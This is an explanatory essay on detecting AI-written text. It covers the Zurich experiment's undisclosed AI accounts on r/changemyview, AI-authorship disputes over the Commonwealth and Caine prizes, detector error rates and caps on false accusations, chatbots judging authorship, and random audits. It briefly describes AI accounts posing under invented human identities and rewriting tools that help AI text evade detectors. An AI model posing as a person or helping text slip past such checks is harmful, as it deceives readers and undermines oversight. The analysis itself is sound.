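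In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts claimed invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor. The researchers wrote in a draft paper that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. They objected that nobody had consented to it, and the researchers decided not to publish.

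Nobody complained, but some users may have kept their suspicions out of the comments because the forum's rules forbid them to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith. A moderator who relied on complaints would still have concluded that the forum had no problem.

### Noticing that a text is wrong

A student who submits a flawless AI essay has still broken the rules, because the essay was supposed to show what the student can do. In nonfiction, though, false statements usually matter more than authorship. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that Steven Rosenbaum acknowledged AI-invented quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about truth in the age of AI. Recognising an AI style wouldn't have shown readers which quotations were false, and they could have checked the quotations without recognising it.

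An editor who checks facts only when a text sounds like AI will miss most mistakes in texts that don't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents contain a serious mistake, and the editor checks the 200 that sound most like AI. If mistakes are equally common in the other 800, the editor will find only 20 of the 100 faulty documents, even with perfect checking. The editor's results would get worse if newer models lost their recognisable style faster than they stopped making mistakes.

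Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker proposed in 2024 that human oversight of AI is a signal detection task. The signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. Flagging one is a hit, and flagging an accurate, fair output is a false alarm.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested whether the design of an AI tool changes how much evidence people want. The researchers showed 290 British adults sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme connected some of them. Some participants had no AI help. Others saw a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. The recommendation appeared alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Everyone judged ten puzzles with feedback and ten without.

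Recommendations made people more willing to say the theme was there. People without AI had an estimated baseline c of +1.16, a strong lean towards "no theme". A recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no clear difference to c. Sensitivity and overall accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups, so a company that compared only accuracy would have missed the change. People with a plain recommendation took an average of 29 seconds per puzzle, compared with 49 seconds for those who explored the evidence without one.

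If d′ were 1, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise hits from 25% to 37% and false alarms from 5% to 9%. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it brought people closer to the neutral point, so whether it was harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their evidence is that people who knew more about the task had similar thresholds overall to those who knew less, which doesn't show that a recommendation moved experts' thresholds as far as novices'.

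The experiment also scored people on finding themes, not on catching GPT-4's mistakes. A direct test of oversight would treat wrong recommendations as the signal and overruling them as hits. Still, a detector's verdict shown beside an essay is a recommendation too, so if teachers react as these participants did, they will accuse more students, guilty and innocent, without getting better at telling them apart.

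### Accusations against prizewinners

In May 2026, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for the Caribbean region with "The Serpent in the Grove". The Week reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI, was suspicious of the story and ran it through Pangram, which labelled all of it AI-generated. Granta, which published the winning stories, asked Claude about it, and AP's *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago* reports that Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said that "perhaps we never will know" whether the judges had rewarded AI plagiarism.

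Nazir denied using AI. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) quotes Nazir as saying the story came from memories of a childhood in rural Trinidad and went through six or seven drafts. Nazir also described often dictating it to a phone that showed only a few lines at a time, and polishing each line before moving on.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed all five regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. Its director-general, Farook (2026), announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories. It had not used detectors, partly because of concerns about consent and the ownership of unpublished work. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that Nazir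 won the overall prize on 30 June, from 7,806 entries. Granta ended its partnership with the prize because, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story*, it no longer wanted to publish work over which it had no editorial control.

The Caine Prize dispute ended similarly. The winner, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe, also denied using AI. The prize's *Press* page describes interviews with the author, judges and original publisher, and an independent forensic investigator's analysis of the drafts. Kundizeza produced four Word documents over up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence of AI use, and the trustees confirmed the award on 11 November 2026.

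Both organisations had an interest in confirming their winners, and drafts can't completely rule out AI help. But the reviews examined how the stories were written, while the accusations rested on style and software. In another case, the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, investigated a novel by Thélyson Orélien and dropped it from their longlist, although Orélien denied using AI.

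The Atlantic, which published the accusation against Kundizeza, defended it in a reply to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). Pangram had labelled the story almost entirely AI and all 25 previous winners entirely human. Most of those winners wrote before ChatGPT existed, so the comparison is evidence that Pangram doesn't routinely mistake this kind of fiction for AI. But 25 correct results are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 11%.

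NPR also notes that all the authors accused in these prize disputes were nonwhite. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, attributes this to racism. Most studies of Pangram have found no false alarms on writing by non-native speakers of English, but even an unbiased detector can produce unequal results if people choose whom to check. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, and two groups each have 10,000 honest writers. If people check 5,000 writers in one group and 500 in the other, they will falsely accuse about 50 in the first and five in the second.

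An accusation can also hurt a writer whom a review later clears. Kundizeza feared that the accusation would derail a writing career, and told NPR that some readers would always be suspicious of the work.

### Detectors and caps on false accusations

Software can check texts that nobody suspects, so it can avoid one cause of verification bias. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. They had four AI models from 2025 or earlier write counterparts of about the same length. The table shows each detector's results when a score of 0.5 or more out of 1 counted as AI.

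| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa, an open-source detector | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed few AI passages only because it called nearly everything AI. Detectors' scores also aren't on a common scale, so a threshold of 0.5 may be strict for one detector and lenient for another. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that an institution first cap false accusations, for example at 0.5% of human texts, then adjust each detector's threshold to stay under the cap and compare how much AI text each one misses. Pangram was the only detector that met a 0.5% cap without missing much more AI text. Even under a 0.01% cap, it missed only about 1% of the passages by most of the models.

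The test was too small to confirm a false-alarm rate below 0.01%. One false alarm among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, so meeting that cap required having none. Even with none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, a university that receives 100,000 human-written essays a year would falsely flag about 150 of them. A cap of 0.5% would allow 500.

Writers can also try to evade detection. After the researchers ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites AI text to seem human-written, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. Jabarian and Imas expect detectors and evasion tools to keep improving in response to each other, and recommend routine public audits of detectors, similar to the stress tests that regulators give banks.

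The fees are low, but the paper's estimate of 2.3 cents per AI passage caught by Pangram leaves out the cost of checking human texts. The full cost is:

cost per AI text caught = fee per text / (share of AI text × hit rate)

If 10% of the texts are AI-written, the cost is about 23 cents for each one caught. Properly investigating a flagged text costs far more, as the prizes' month-long reviews show.

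### Asking a chatbot, or a second detector

By putting its question to Claude, Granta assumed that a language model can recognise AI text and will answer accordingly. Laubrock found that a model can do the first without the second. Laubrock tested six openly available models, both before and after the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. He recorded the models' internal activity as they read German texts, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from that activity whether AI had written each text.

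The probes separated human from AI text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Assistant training lowered the average sensitivity of the answers by 0.34. In pilot work with commercial models, GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of the chat messages it had written itself, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

More training didn't reliably fix this. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's training, its answers improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong for chat messages. Telling a model how common AI text is could also cause errors, since most of the assistant versions changed their answers more than the information justified.

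Newer commercial models can do much better, as Desai and colleagues showed with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. A chatbot's verdict is therefore useful only if someone has measured that model's hit and false-alarm rates on similar texts, however long and confident its explanation is.

Using two detectors is safer than using one, but they may miss the same texts. Visokay and colleagues compared an open version of Pangram with Binoculars, which works on a different principle. On a benchmark of AI text, the detectors missed 28% and 27%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 7.6% of the texts. In general, for miss rates m₁ and m₂ with correlation r:

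share missed by both = m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

The measured correlation was 0.27, which makes the shared blind spot about 13%. Detectors from the same developer were more likely to miss the same texts. The commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the open version missed, but only 4% of those the open version caught.

The open version and Binoculars made unrelated mistakes on human text. Of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, only 5,278 (0.3%) were flagged by both detectors. An institution that acts only when both agree would therefore rarely act against human writers, but it would catch 58% of the AI texts on the benchmark. Acting when either detector flags a text would catch 87% but cause many more false alarms.

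### Checks that don't start from suspicion

A random audit can be used to estimate how much AI text nobody reported. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, and teachers correctly report 160 as AI-written. The university then picks 400 of the 10,000 at random and interviews each author about the sources, the argument and the drafts. If 40 turn out to be AI-written, the 10,000 probably include between 700 and 1,300 AI-written essays, so teachers reported between 12% and 23% of them. Repeating the audit every year would show whether reports fell because there was less AI text or because teachers noticed less of it.

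Half-hour interviews would take 200 hours, and interviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly concluded that 2% of honest students had used AI, they would falsely accuse about seven of the 400 and overestimate the amount of AI text. The university could use the audit only to estimate totals, which would avoid unfair punishments and might make students more willing to admit using AI. Because selection is random, being chosen also doesn't imply guilt.

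An institution can measure how well its reviewers notice AI text by mixing texts of known origin into the queue, as Scarfe and colleagues did with exam answers. The hit rate is the share of AI texts that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts from before 2020 that they flag. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 AI texts, their true hit rate is probably between 30% and 50%. To separate noticing from reporting, the institution could ask reviewers privately to rate their suspicion of every text, including those they wouldn't report.

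The texts of known origin used to test reviewers have to resemble the texts they see in practice. If the AI texts are unedited chatbot replies and real users edit theirs, reviewers will seem better at spotting AI text than they are. The human texts have to be realistic too. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used raised far more false alarms on old web pages than on benchmark texts. Some of these errors seemed to come from the sites' templates, which a collection of clean essays would not contain.

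Planted texts also take up reviewers' time, which is a serious burden in peer review, where most reviewers are unpaid. They raise the share of AI text in the queue too, which can shift reviewers' thresholds. The method is particularly well suited to staff who check AI output, because their job is to notice errors, and a manager can test this by inserting a known mistake into a document and seeing whether anyone finds it.

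Records of how a text was made can help when a particular writer is under suspicion. Suppose nine in ten honest writers can produce convincing dated drafts, and one in ten people who used AI can fake them. If other evidence makes it 75% likely that AI wrote a text, convincing drafts lower the probability to 25%, and having none raises it to 96%. But one honest writer in ten would have no convincing drafts to show, so an institution that treated missing drafts as proof would punish people for the way they work. Someone who writes on paper, or dictates to a phone and overwrites each version, may have few dated drafts.

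Asking for records in advance would reduce that problem, but everyone would have to store drafts and perhaps let strangers read them. The Caine Prize has chosen a lighter rule for 2027. Publishers and shortlisted writers will have to make a declaration about AI use, judges will get guidance on raising concerns, and the prize will publish its procedure for reviewing them. A declaration won't stop someone willing to lie, and the Commonwealth prize already required entrants to confirm that they had not used AI. But honest writers can learn from the declaration what help the prize allows before they submit, and from the published procedure what evidence to keep.
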